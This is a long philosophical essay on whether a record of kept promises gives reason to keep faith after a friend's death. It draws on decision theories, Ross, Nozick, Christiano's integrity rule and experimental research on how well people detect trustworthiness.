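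Kauppinen (2020) argues in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* that a past investment is sunk only if nothing you can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. If you paid $120 for a concert ticket and someone gives you a free ticket to a better concert, the $120 is sunk, because going to the worse concert won't make your ticket a better purchase. He contrasts this with a biologist who has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's cattle feed. The company offers her a splendid laboratory but will reverse everything she achieved if she accepts. Kauppinen thinks she has a reason of self-interest to refuse, even if a pill would make her forget the campaign, because accepting would make her past worse.

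If you spent years trying to be a faithful friend, failing your friend at the end would spoil that. Kauppinen's claim, though, is about what is good for you, whether or not you want it. Someone who doesn't mind having spoiled the friendship may be missing something valuable, but she isn't making a mistake about how to get what she wants.

### The story you can tell about yourself

Doody starts by noting that people feel pressure to honour some sunk costs but not others. Suppose you bought an opera ticket for $100 and would now rather stay at home. You may feel you ought to go, although you would happily stay in if you had found the ticket in the street. But if a clerk had handed you the ticket by mistake in place of a $100 note, you would also have lost $100, yet you would probably feel no pressure to go.

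Doody's explanation is that people want to tell a plausible and flattering story about their choices. If you buy a $100 opera ticket and stay home, you are clearly worse off than if you had stayed home without buying it. If you go, you can say that you wanted to see the opera all along. He thinks this desire developed because people prefer partners who seem consistent and competent. But we now have it for its own sake, much as we enjoy calorie-free sweeteners, so it can move you even when nobody else will hear the story.

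By this standard, however, you would have no reason to hide breaking the promise. Having the boat without doing the typing is worth 100, the best result any series of choices could have got you. Breaking the promise would instead undermine a different story you could tell, that you kept the first fifty promises for your friend's sake. If you stop as soon as nobody can check, it looks more as though you kept them because he was watching. You may well want to avoid that, but someone who only wants a flattering story could also tell herself that the museum wouldn't have been interested.

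People commonly feel pressure to finish what somebody else started. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants and found that people tend to stick with something because someone else has invested in it. Whether that person would see what they did made no difference, so you could easily still feel this pressure after your friend's death. But the effect was no stronger when the two people were close, which suggests that it isn't loyalty and that you might feel much the same about a stranger's unfinished notebooks.

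*Choices without preferences*, a paper by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, offers a more modest defence of sticking to past choices, according to a description by the business school IESE. People who have no settled preference between two options can pick one and then reasonably stay with it for the sake of consistency. This defence doesn't help here, because you can say whether a few free weekends are worth more to you than finishing the notebooks.

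### One act that stands for many

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, accepts that ignoring sunk costs may be the right rule for making money, but not that it is the right rule for choosing in general. He points out that we think our commitments to other people matter even when breaking them wouldn't reduce our future returns. This describes how people think, and an economist could reply that they are wrong. But Nozick also explains how a history of sticking to a principle might give you a reason to stick to it again.

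Suppose you want a snack late in the evening. One snack will hardly affect your health, so it seems worth having. But if you have adopted the principle of never eating between meals, this snack stands for all the others, and you weigh it against the harm they would all do. Your past effort adds to the pressure to refuse. If you can't keep to this principle after working at it for so long, you have little reason to think you could keep to a new one, which is why Nozick calls the old principle "the one life-raft in sight".

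Fifty kept promises could work the same way. If you break the next one, you may lose confidence in your ability to keep promises, and so keep fewer. But these are later effects of breaking the promise, and you have already counted them. Nozick insists that the argument isn't purely about the future, because breaking the principle has these effects only on people who honour sunk costs. That may be true, but once you have counted the effects, your record gives you no further reason to keep the promise.

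Nozick's idea of symbolic utility goes further, because it lets an act get value from what it stands for as well as from what it causes. In one of his examples from Freudian psychology, washing your hands stands for getting rid of guilt, and some people wash repeatedly although it doesn't remove the guilt. Nozick thinks this kind of connection can also be healthy. Treating someone well may stand for being a caring or unselfish person, and may be worth doing partly for that reason.

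Typing up the notebooks might stand for your whole friendship. The figure of 10 doesn't include this symbolic value, because the typing doesn't cause the friendship. If the friendship matters enough to you, the symbolic value could exceed 10, and typing would then be rational on Nozick's broader theory. Your record would also matter, because the typing could hardly stand for a long friendship if there hadn't been one.

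Nozick admits that there is no detailed theory of symbolic utility yet. He doesn't know how much value passes from the thing symbolised to the act, and he says that it doesn't follow the usual expected-value formula, so a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal needn't have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value. He also warns that people have died in duels to maintain their honour, and says that when a symbolic act does great harm, a rational person will look for another that is almost as satisfying. But if you named the boat after your friend instead of doing the typing, most people would think the gesture kind and still expect you to do the typing, so they must care about something besides the symbol.

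### The promise itself

People who think you should keep faith now probably care that you promised. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that when ordinary people keep a promise because they think they ought to, they are thinking about having made it, not about the consequences. He imagined two men dying together, alone, one of whom has promised the other something and can still do it. Keeping the promise can't strengthen anyone's confidence in promises, since both men will soon be dead, but Ross thought the duty remained.

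Ross thought a more urgent duty can outweigh a promise, so you may break a minor appointment to help at an accident. But a slightly better result isn't enough. If keeping your promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would let you do 1,001 for someone else, he denied that it's obvious you should break it.

On this view, your record is irrelevant, because the first promise bound you as much as the fifty-first does. The promise does answer the sunk cost objection, though. You can't change the fact that you made it, but whether you keep it depends on whether you type, so your options differ in a way that involves the past.

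Your friend's death makes it harder to say whom you would wrong. A dead man can't be disappointed, and he may no longer have any interests. In the 1980s the philosopher George Pitcher answered that we harm the person who was alive before the death. This doesn't require anything to travel back in time, as Kauppinen illustrates with an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that depended on how long the fighting would last. Likewise, if you throw the notebooks away, your friend will have spent his last weeks relying on someone who was going to let him down.

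That seems to explain well what would be wrong with throwing them away. But someone who doesn't care about doing wrong could accept all of it and still ask how typing would serve her own aims.

Nozick explains why your friend would have wanted you to care. Nozick wouldn't be very reassured to learn that someone held a principle because it reassured other people, and would want them to think it was *correct*.

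### Why should the present be special?

The sunk cost objection is convincing partly because the past seems over and done with. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) thinks people give the present too much importance. Both causal and evidential decision theorists judge acts by the situation at the moment of decision. Greene thinks you should instead follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. If your friend could tell what you would do, that plan was to type up his notebooks.

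Greene connects this with a more familiar attitude to time, most people's preference for having a painful operation behind them rather than ahead of them. Few philosophers object to this preference, but Greene does, because he thinks it leads to bad planning. He argues that the focus on the present seems obviously right only when we ignore its results, and that we should judge principles of rationality by how reliably they get people what they value. He grants that it may seem bizarre to consult the past when making a decision.

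This is a serious challenge to judging the choice from the moment of decision, but it doesn't show that your record gives you a reason to keep faith now. If your friend would have given you the boat whatever you planned to do, the plan with no typing was worth 100 from the beginning. Parfit would also object that Greene has shown only which principles it is useful to follow.

### What each theory makes of your record

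The main decision theories find different uses for fifty kept promises:

| Theory | What your record is | When it bears on the typing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | An asset | When someone will still see it |
| EDT | Evidence about yourself | When you care about what typing would be evidence of |
| FDT | Earlier outputs of your decision procedure | When your friend's forecast depended on what that procedure outputs now |
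| UDT | Part of the situation your policy responds to | When typing, given such a record, belongs to the policy that looked best at the start |

For a causal decision theorist, a record of reliability is valuable only while it can bring her future benefits. Nobody will see what she does with the notebooks, so her reputation is safe either way, and she keeps the boat without doing the typing.

An evidential decision theorist asks what you would learn from the typing. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of how likely you are to keep a promise: the number you have kept plus one, divided by the number you have made plus two. If you have made and kept fifty promises, the estimate becomes 52/53, or about 98%, if you keep the next one and 51/53, or about 96%, if you break it. If you had made and kept only one, the estimates would be 75% and 50%. So the longer your record of keeping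 promises, the less bad news you get from breaking one, whereas most people think it is worse to betray an old friend than a new one.

But the rule treats all promises alike, and this may be the first that nobody could check. If you count only promises of that kind, you have no record, and the estimate will be 2/3 if you type and 1/3 if you don't. Typing would be good news about the sort of friend you have been. If you cared enough about that, typing could be worth 10 to you on EDT, even though it can't change why you kept the other fifty promises. A causal decision theorist would think you were making a sacrifice just to get good news about yourself. And if you already know why you kept those promises, you learn nothing new about that by typing.

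Consulting your own record is in any case an odd way to look at yourself. Hinchman's *Trust and Will* distinguishes trusting your earlier judgment from relying on evidence that your judgment has been reliable. When you promised, you judged that you should do the typing. You can simply act on that judgment, unless you have good evidence against it or something relevant has changed. Your friend's death isn't a relevant change, since you both expected it. If you have to consult your record before you can act, Hinchman thinks you are alienated from yourself. But his point is about when to leave a decision closed. If you do reopen this one, you will still be weighing 90 against 100.

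According to functional decision theory, you have a reason to type only if your friend's forecast depended on what your decision procedure outputs now. If he went by your record alone, it may not have, just as thirty years of returned favours may not have shown your neighbour what you would do in your last harvest. But if your procedure is a rule like "he trusted me, so I'll do it", which is too simple to treat this case differently from the earlier ones, you do have a reason to type, because a different output now would mean different outputs then, and so a different record.

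An updateless decision theorist can even treat a good record as something to exploit. Suppose each of the fifty-one promises was part of an exchange that brought you 100 and would cost you 10 to honour, and your friend traded with you as long as you had never let him down. If he went only by your record, the policies compare like this:

- Keep all fifty-one: 51 × 90 = 4,590
- Keep fifty, then break the last: 50 × 90 + 100 = 4,600

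The best policy is to be faithful until he dies. If he could also have foreseen what you would do after his death, he would have kept the boat, and the second policy would be worth only 4,500, so you should keep all fifty-one. Your record is the same in both cases, and only what your friend could foresee differs.

The record is not a reason in itself under any of the four theories. If a stranger with no such history had the same aims and prospects as you, and your friend's forecast had depended on her decision in the same way, the same choice would be rational for both of you under each theory. But it usually matters to loyal people that this was their friend, and that he relied on them for years. A decision theorist can include all of that among the things you care about, but on that view loyalty is weighed against the others, and you should abandon it if the typing would take too much of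 your time.

But ordinary loyalty doesn't depend on a record of kept promises either. If you asked someone loyal why she was spending her evenings typing out old counts of terns, she would probably say that a friend had asked her to and she had said yes, and she might not think to mention the fifty other promises she had kept.

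## How well must others read us, and how well do they?

Someone who types up a dead friend's notebooks because she said she would is probably easy to recognize as trustworthy, and her friend may have offered her the boat because he could see this. If he couldn't have told her apart from a cheat, he would have been just as likely to offer it to the cheat. So, judged in advance and by your own aims, a policy of keeping your word is worth having only if other people can tell, at least roughly, who will follow one.

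### The threshold

Let *B* be what you gain when someone trusts you, and *c* what you then lose by keeping faith. Let *f* be the chance that they trust you if your policy is to keep faith, and *u* the chance if your policy is to betray them. Whenever someone trusts her, a faithful person ends up with *B* − *c* and an unfaithful one with *B*. Keeping faith is therefore the better policy if:

- *f* × (*B* − *c*) > *u* × *B*

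Suppose people read both kinds equally well, so that they trust a faithful person with probability *r* and an unfaithful one with probability 1 − *r*. The condition becomes *r*(*B* − *c*) > (1 − *r*)*B*, which rearranges to:

- *r* > *B* / (2*B* − *c*)

In the harvest case, *r* has to be above 100/190, or about 53%. If you lost 90 instead of 10 by returning the help, *r* would have to be above 100/110, or about 91%. A hitchhiker who values her life at $1,000,000 and owes $1,000 needs a driver who can read her correctly just over 50.02% of the time.

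The weak predictor in Critch's *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* reads you perfectly only a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses at random. If half the guesses are right, *r* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. That is more than enough for Newcomb's problem, but the margin is smaller in the harvest case, where returning help is worth 0.55 × 90 = 49.5 and leaving is worth 0.45 × 100 = 45. If the work lost you 20 instead of 10, returning help would be worth only 44, and leaving would be the better policy.

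The value of each policy also depends on what your neighbour does when they can't read you. If they help everyone in that case, a faithful farmer always gets help and an unfaithful one gets it nine times in ten, so both policies are worth 90. If they stay at home, a faithful farmer gets help one time in ten and an unfaithful one never does, so faithfulness is worth 9 and unfaithfulness 0. Being readable is worth more among suspicious people, although everyone does worse among them.

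### Lies

The evidence suggests that liars give little away, although Freud thought that nobody could keep a secret because "betrayal oozes out of him at every pore." *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by the psychologists Bond and DePaulo, combines results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

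If your neighbour believed promises at those rates, a policy of promising and returning help would be worth 0.61 × 90 = 54.9, and one of promising and leaving would be worth 53. Returning help would be slightly better, as long as you lost less than about 13 by doing the work.

The best individual judges scored about 75%, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, but this isn't evidence that they were more skilled than the rest, because with so many judges, guessing alone would have produced scores as high. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, though some other studies have found that secret service agents and federal officers do better.

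These experiments may underestimate how well people can detect a planned betrayal. In a typical one, the researcher tells an actor to lie, so the actor has little to feel guilty about. A farmer who plans to cheat her neighbour has made that choice herself, so she may feel guilty and show it.

### Half an hour's conversation

In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested something closer to trust. They had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. If both players in a game cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. So a player who meant to defect had a good reason to seem cooperative. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were right 11 percentage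 points more often than the researchers estimated they would be by chance.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object that this estimate of chance was too low. It was the accuracy expected from someone who guesses at random but predicts cooperation as often as the participants did. Suppose 70% of players cooperate and a guesser predicts cooperation 70% of the time. She will be right 58% of the time, but predicting cooperation for everyone would make her right 70% of the time. By that standard, the participants in 1993 did no better than chance.

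This is a fair warning to trustors, but it matters less to a trustee. If 70% of farmers in a district return help, a neighbour who helps everyone is also right 70% of the time. That is far above 53%, yet you would gain nothing by being faithful, because the neighbour would help you anyway. Your gain depends on the gap between *f* and *u*, and people's predictions can show such a gap even when they would have been right more often by predicting cooperation every time.

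Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, use an odds ratio to measure how well players distinguish cooperators from defectors. They divide the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate by the odds that she predicts it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means that players can't tell the two apart. They ran three new experiments and combined them with the 1993 study and two replications. In all of these, people talked for ten to thirty minutes before playing.

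The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. If players read cooperators and defectors equally well, *r* is about 60%, with a range from about 54% to 65%. Even 54% is more than the harvest case requires. At 60%, keeping faith leaves you better off as long as you give up less than a third of what you gain from being trusted.

However, players tended to predict more cooperation than there was, which helps defectors. If your neighbour expects 80% of faithful farmers to return help, a ratio of 2.19 means they will expect about 65% of unfaithful ones to do so too. Keeping faith then leaves you better off only if you give up less than about 19 by doing so.

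The results also varied. One of the three new studies found no ability to predict. The one with the strongest result revealed everyone's decisions afterwards, so its players had reputations to protect. Without that study, the combined ratio falls to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues doubt that any of the experiments completely removed the fear of later consequences, since students who have chatted face to face may expect to meet again on campus.

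*Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) suggests that people are worse at predicting who will defect when nobody knows that a game is coming. Perhaps players in the other experiments were reading what each intended to do in that particular game more than each other's general character. That would help a faithful farmer, since her neighbour also talks to her with a particular harvest in mind.

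### Share or grab

Belot and colleagues tested people on higher-stakes choices, using recordings of a Dutch television show. Two players each chose whether to share or grab a prize, which had a median value of about €1,700. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. Only 43% of players shared.

The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mainly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of how likely each player was to share. After hearing the players speak to each other, viewers rated those who went on to share as 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who grabbed. Converted to a plain yes or no, the estimates were right only 52% of the time.

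Viewers could have learned more from the players' promises than they did. Of the players who promised to share without being asked, 73% shared, compared with 28% of those who made no promise. When the presenter asked players directly, they nearly always promised to share, but only 26% did. Viewers raised their estimates by about 5 points after an unprompted promise, though the real difference was almost 50. They couldn't tell sincere unprompted promises from insincere ones, but they had some success when the presenter had asked the player without warning.

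Since the estimates averaged 52%, a 7-point gap means roughly 56% for sharers and 49% for grabbers. If your neighbour helped people with those probabilities, returning help would be worth 50.4 and leaving would be worth 49.

But a neighbour who calculates wouldn't behave like that. They gain 90 if you return the help and lose 10 if you don't, so they should help whenever they think you are more than 10% likely to return it. Both 49% and 56% are well above that, so your neighbour would help either way, and you would do better with a policy of leaving. A slight impression of your character affects you only if the person deciding whether to help is close to undecided. If your neighbour stood to gain 10 and lose 10, they would need to be more than 50% confident that you would return the help, and a small doubt could lose you the whole 100.

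### Faces

People seem to learn almost nothing about a stranger's trustworthiness from a photograph alone. But Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2012), in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection*, reported the opposite after five studies with the Trust Game. Participants of all levels of intelligence seemed to detect trustworthy strangers from their faces without effort. They did worse when the photographs included hair and clothing, although most people preferred those photographs.

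In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) put the accuracy in studies of this kind at about 55%. They add that many of the studies used the same set of photographs, and that some deliberately picked the photographs people had already judged most accurately.

In their own first experiment, 56 students saw unaltered photographs of 31 trustees and chose whether to send each of them 10 Swiss francs. The students sent money more often to people who looked trustworthy to them, but not to people who were actually trustworthy. They earned an average of 257 francs, compared with an expected 260 from choosing at random and 310 from never trusting anyone. In a second experiment, 266 other students were paid more for better predictions, but they couldn't pick out the trustworthy people either.

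An experiment with men in Munich shows how easily people can seem able to read others. Each man decided how much money to pass to a partner, who had already either trusted him with money or kept it. Other people then guessed what 54 of the men had done, using photographs of the men and knowing whether each man's partner had trusted him. Their guesses were better than chance, but only because they correctly expected the trusted men to give more. Among the 41 trusted men, the photographs did not help.

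Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the available studies and found modest accuracy, with a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. They thought this was unlikely to be of practical use. In the newest experiment, reported in SKEMA Business School's *Can we tell whether a stranger is trustworthy* (2026), 357 people in Paris, Lyon and Nice were right about half the time. One of the researchers, Astrid Hopfensitz, had also worked on the more optimistic studies of 2012. By 2017, she, de Neys and Bonnefon had concluded in *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* that people do slightly better than chance after talking to someone or watching a video, and have a harder time with pictures.

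The table sets the benefit of being trusted at 100 and assumes that trustors act on their impressions at the rates shown.

| What the trustor goes by | Trusts the faithful | Trusts the unfaithful | Keeping faith pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reading one time in ten, otherwise a coin toss | 55% | 45% | 18 |
| A statement that may be a lie | 61% | 53% | 13 |
| A speech on a game show | 56% | 49% | 13 |
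| A conversation of 10 to 30 minutes | 60% | 40% | 33 |
| A photograph | 50% | 50% | 0 |

### People who know you

Almost all of this research is about strangers, whereas your neighbour has known you for thirty years. The exceptions are tiny. In one of the replications that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, the few players who already knew each other made no mistakes. In one of the team's own experiments, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

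Someone who has known you for years can also use your past behaviour. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) found that people sent 42% more money to partners with trustworthy-looking faces when they had only the face to go by. When they also knew how a partner had behaved before, the difference fell to 6%. So an old neighbour may predict you much better than a stranger could, but mostly because the neighbour knows how you have behaved.

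### When checking has a price

Trustors can look more closely at the people they deal with if they think it is worth the trouble. The economist Werner Güth and the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt built evolutionary models of this choice. In these models, types of people who do well become more common, and trustors can give up some of their payoff to find out what type they are dealing with.

The harvest figures give a simple version. Suppose a share *p* of farmers return help, and that your neighbour can find out for certain whether you are one of them at a cost of 1, perhaps by spending an evening asking about you. They can expect:

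- From staying at home: 0
- From helping without checking: 90*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 10
- From checking, and helping only if you would return it: 90*p* − 1

Checking is the best option when *p* is between about 1% and 90%. In that range, faithful farmers get 90 and unfaithful ones get nothing, so faithful farmers become more common. Once they make up more than 90% of the district, neighbours stop checking and help everyone. Faithful farmers then still get 90, but unfaithful ones get 100, so unfaithful farmers become more common. The population settles at about 90% faithful.

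At that point your neighbour is indifferent between checking and helping without checking. If neighbours check one farmer in ten, unfaithful farmers get help nine times in ten, and both kinds of farmer average 90. You therefore have no selfish reason to prefer one policy to the other. If checking cost 9 or more, it would never be worthwhile. Faithful farmers would then fall to a tenth of the district, at which point helping without checking would no longer be worthwhile either, and farmers would stop helping one another.

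The model assumes that an honest check is possible. Manson and colleagues describe an alternative in which deceivers get better at seeming trustworthy while their targets get better at doubting them. This could leave a population with a lot of cooperation and a little exploitation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* adds that the two sides may not end up evenly matched. Successful cheats gain a great deal from each victim, so they may have more reason to improve than their targets do.

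Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro have built a similar idea into game theory. In ordinary game theory, a player who considers switching from cooperation to defection assumes that the other player's choice will stay the same. A translucent player thinks that the other player may detect the switch and defect too.

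In the version of the harvest where you and your neighbour each decide whether to work the other's field on the same day, α is the chance that a change of mind would show in time, and β is the chance that your neighbour will work if they notice nothing. You can expect 100β − 10 if you work and 100β(1 − α) if you decide to leave, so working is better if 100αβ is more than 10. If you are sure that your neighbour means to work, working is better whenever the chance of giving yourself away is above 10%.

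This is an ordinary causal reason, so Parfit could accept it. But it applies only if your change of mind shows before your neighbour acts. Once your corn is in the barn, you can reveal your intentions without losing the help.

### Is everyday life full of Newcomb problems?

Some decision theorists think that most dealings between people are weaker versions of Newcomb's problem, which looks exotic only because its predictor is perfect. You constantly reveal how you make decisions through your expression, posture, tone of voice and habits, and other people use this when they decide whom to hire or live with. Their predictions don't have to be very accurate, so long as you would have given them a different impression if you were going to act differently.

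A job interview shows how this might work. A candidate who seems confident will get a job worth $100,000, however she behaves in the interview. A candidate who seems shy will get nothing if she is timid, and if she is bold, the interviewer will laugh at her, which is worth −$10. But a candidate who knows she will be timid seems shy, and one who knows she will be bold seems confident. Once she is in the room, being bold makes no difference if she seems confident and gets her laughed at if she seems shy. A candidate who reasons like this will be timid, so she will seem shy and not get the job.

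The experiments support a modest version of this claim. People reveal enough about their trustworthiness in half an hour's conversation to make keeping faith worthwhile when the sacrifice is small compared with the benefit. When the sacrifice is more than a third of the benefit, the measured accuracy is too low to make it worthwhile. Many everyday examples also involve reputation. An unreliable person who can't keep a job may put employers off with her manner, but they have probably also noticed her absences.

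The interview may also work differently. Suppose some people mind being laughed at much more than others, and this makes them both look shy and act timidly. Interviewers could then predict timidity quite well from how shy candidates look, but a shy candidate who resolved to be bold would still look shy, so she would be laughed at and gain nothing from her resolution.

### The tickle defence

The experiments with conversations and faces measure how well impressions match behaviour *across people*. But your policy affects your chance of being trusted only if you would have made a different impression with a different policy. Slepian and Ames (2016) had judges rate photographs of people who later chose whether to lie to a series of partners. They proposed that looks are linked to honesty because people with trustworthy faces expect others to trust them and behave accordingly. If so, an observer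 could predict honesty from a face, but deciding to be honest wouldn't give you a more trustworthy face.

Philosophers call a similar point the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed at length in the 1980s. It began as a defence of evidential decision theory, which seems to tell Susan not to smoke. Her lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle". If Susan has already noticed whether she has the urge, she has that evidence before she decides. Smoking will tell her nothing more, so the theory allows her to smoke.

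The same thing can happen in the harvest. Suppose half of all farmers feel a strong pull to leave as soon as their own corn is in. Of these, 80% would leave and 20% would return help. For the other half, the percentages are reversed. Neighbours can see the pull in a farmer's face and help exactly those who don't feel it. Now take the version in which you have to work your neighbour's field before finding out whether they have worked yours.

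Across all farmers, 80% of those who work get help, and so do 20% of those who don't. An evidential decision theorist who doesn't know whether she feels the pull will value working at 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and leaving at 20, so she will work. But if she looks inward first, the sums change:

| | Working | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| She feels the pull | −10 | 0 |
| She doesn't feel it | 90 | 100 |

She should leave no matter what she finds. Her neighbours are 80% accurate, far above the 53% threshold, but she would gain nothing by being faithful because they respond to the pull, not to what she does about it. A functional decision theorist would also leave, since the pull plays the same role here as Susan's lesion.

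The threshold formula therefore needs values of *f* and *u* for people who feel as you do, and none of the experiments provides them. A player who was strongly tempted to defect but cooperated anyway may have looked just like a defector to her partners.

But the tickle defence works only if you know your own inclinations and others base their predictions on them. A neighbour who has watched you for years may predict that you'll want to go but will stay and finish. Noticing that you want to go doesn't tell you whether the neighbour is right, because you haven't yet decided. The correlation also survives if the predictor has simulated your thoughts, as in Neal's case for one-boxing, since the simulated farmer notices the same desire and then has to decide whether to act on it.

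## When would this reasoning let someone break faith?

To apply the threshold formula, you would have to know how well your neighbour reads people who feel as you do, and hardly anyone knows that. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2016) uses a rule that doesn't require this estimate. As a consequentialist, he chooses acts for their consequences, but when he imagines picking an option, he pretends that picking it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who picks it.

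In this pretence, people know what you will do before you do it, as well as afterwards. Suppose a friend has told you a secret and you are thinking of passing it on. If she had known that you would, she probably wouldn't have told you, so you count the loss of her confidence as a reason against passing it on, even though she has already confided in you. In the harvest case, a neighbour who knew that you would leave would have stayed at home, so leaving is worth 0 and clearing the field is worth 90.

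Christiano (2013) had already proposed a theory with a similar structure in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*. His "T-consequentialism" recommends whichever act would have the best consequences *if T-consequentialism recommended it*. It recommends keeping a friend's secret because she wouldn't confide in you if your theory recommended betraying her. He argued that the theory can't defeat itself, because any other recommendation would by definition have worse consequences. But this works only if your friend knows which theory you follow, and most people's friends don't. The 2016 rule is about what kind of person you are, which friends know something about.

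### Where expectations come from

Christiano admits that your later decision has no magical influence on what people expected of you. They go by their dealings with you and with people like you, your reputation, their reasoning about what you might do, and how you look and sound. But he thinks each of these gives you a reason to behave well:

- What you do now affects your reputation and what people expect of you next time.
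- It also affects how they treat people like you, whose decisions tend to go the same way as yours.
- People who reason about you are imperfectly simulating your way of deciding, so their conclusions depend on it.
- If people read character without bias, being someone who would keep faith causes them to see you as one.

These influences must add up to 100% of what people expect, so he thinks replacing them all with one magical influence leads to roughly the same decisions.

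This works well for a farmer who is staying. If her neighbour goes only by what she did the year before, she loses next year's exchange, worth 90, by leaving his field uncut. In the pretence she loses this year's exchange instead, which is worth the same.

Your last harvest has no next year, so that part of the influence is missing, leaving mostly your neighbour's reasoning about you and their impression of you. Suppose they would certainly help a farmer who returns help, and that these two influences reduce the probability of their helping one who leaves by *s*. By the same calculation as for a neighbour's gut feeling under functional decision theory, you should clear the field if *s* is above 10%. The rule therefore gives the right answer here even if most of the influence is missing. But if the work lost you 60 instead of 10, *s* would have to be above 60%, and the rule would have you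 clear the field even if it were lower.

### When nobody could ever know

Christiano also considers a case in which nobody will ever learn what you did, and the people involved know nothing about you or anyone like you. He thinks that as cases get closer to this one, the downside of bad behaviour stays large almost all the way and then drops sharply, rather than shrinking steadily.

In his example, Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing if Bob treats her badly. He expects her opinion of Bob to change up to ten times as much if she catches him when the chance was 5%, partly because she needs a penalty ten times as large to deter Bob equally well. She also sees a tenth as many such cases, so she learns more from each one. And people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he probably won't get caught.

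If Bob loses 20 when Alice has a 50% chance of catching him, and 200 when she has a 5% chance, his expected loss is 10 both times. But there must be a limit to what Alice can do to him. If she can't make him lose more than 400, his expected loss falls below 10 once her chance of catching him is below 2.5%. A commenter on the post also noted that we usually can't tell how likely someone thought he was to get caught.

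In the extreme case, where no such loss remains, Christiano gives different reasons. He thinks complete integrity is best for society and close to best for him, and he is happy to give up the difference. It is also simpler than calculating when he can get away with less. These are good reasons for a generous and busy person, but they don't apply to the harvest case, because the 10 you lose already takes account of your generosity and comparing 100 with 90 is easy.

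### Trustors the reasoning doesn't cover

Suppose your neighbour helps everyone out of carelessness, but would have stayed at home had they known you would leave. Under Christiano's rule, you should clear the field. Under updateless decision theory, you can leave once such neighbours are common enough. Now suppose your neighbour would help even someone they knew would leave, perhaps as a religious duty. Pretending that they knew then changes nothing, so you can leave under Christiano's rule too, unless you mind what everyone else would know. Yet most people would think it at least as bad to cheat this neighbour as the careless one.

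A neighbour may also be unable to predict what you will do. If they toss a coin to decide whether to help, a policy of returning help is worth 45 and a policy of leaving is worth 50. Under the rule, you still clear the field, because you pretend that they knew what you would do. But Christiano doesn't always pretend this. If he and a partner were trying to pick the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that if he picked 17, she would know he was the kind of person who picks 17. He refers readers to updateless decision theory for such cases. A neighbour with a coin knows no more about you than his partner knows about the number, so it is hard to see why he should pretend in one case and not the other.

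This reasoning could let an egoist abandon a baby, because a baby depends on people without predicting what they will do. Suppose you and a baby are the only survivors of a shipwreck. She would act no differently if she knew you were going to abandon her, so you would lose nothing by her knowing. Christiano would look after her because her life is one of the consequences he cares about. An egoist would have to rely on the pretence that everyone else knew, which gives no reason to stay here because the egoist gained nothing from anyone else's expectations. The case is different if parents leave their baby with you, because they formed a view of you first.

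Large institutions may have no view of you in particular. Critch wants to deserve the trust of the societies and institutions that have given him and his colleagues influence, and he won't write the disingenuous grant applications he thinks are common. Suppose a fund gives 100 each to 10,000 researchers, and each loses 10 by spending it as promised. One in a hundred of them decides as you do, and if all of those cheat, the chance that the fund exists falls from 100% to 99%. A policy of cheating is worth 99 to you, and honesty is worth 90. A selfish follower of functional decision theory would therefore cheat. One who cared equally about the other researchers would not, because the others would lose about 9,000 in expectation, while the hundred cheats could save only 1,000 between them.

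### When the trust was worth too little

Suppose your neighbour's help was worth only 5 to you and returning it will lose you 10. You would rather they had known you would leave without helping in return, and had stayed at home. So if you count only your own interests, the rule allows you to leave.

The pretence can also mislead someone who cares equally about both farmers. Suppose your neighbour lost 10 by helping you and will gain 12 if you help them. The sums are:

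| What happens | You | Your neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your neighbour does not help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Your neighbour helps, you return it | −5 | 2 | −3 |
| Your neighbour helps, you leave | 5 | −10 | −5 |

Your neighbour has already helped, so an ordinary consequentialist compares −3 with −5 and clears the field. Under the pretence, leaving means your neighbour never helped, so you compare −3 with 0 and leave. The rule makes you *less* faithful here, because you ignore a loss your neighbour has really suffered.

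### Extorted promises and promises to wrongdoers

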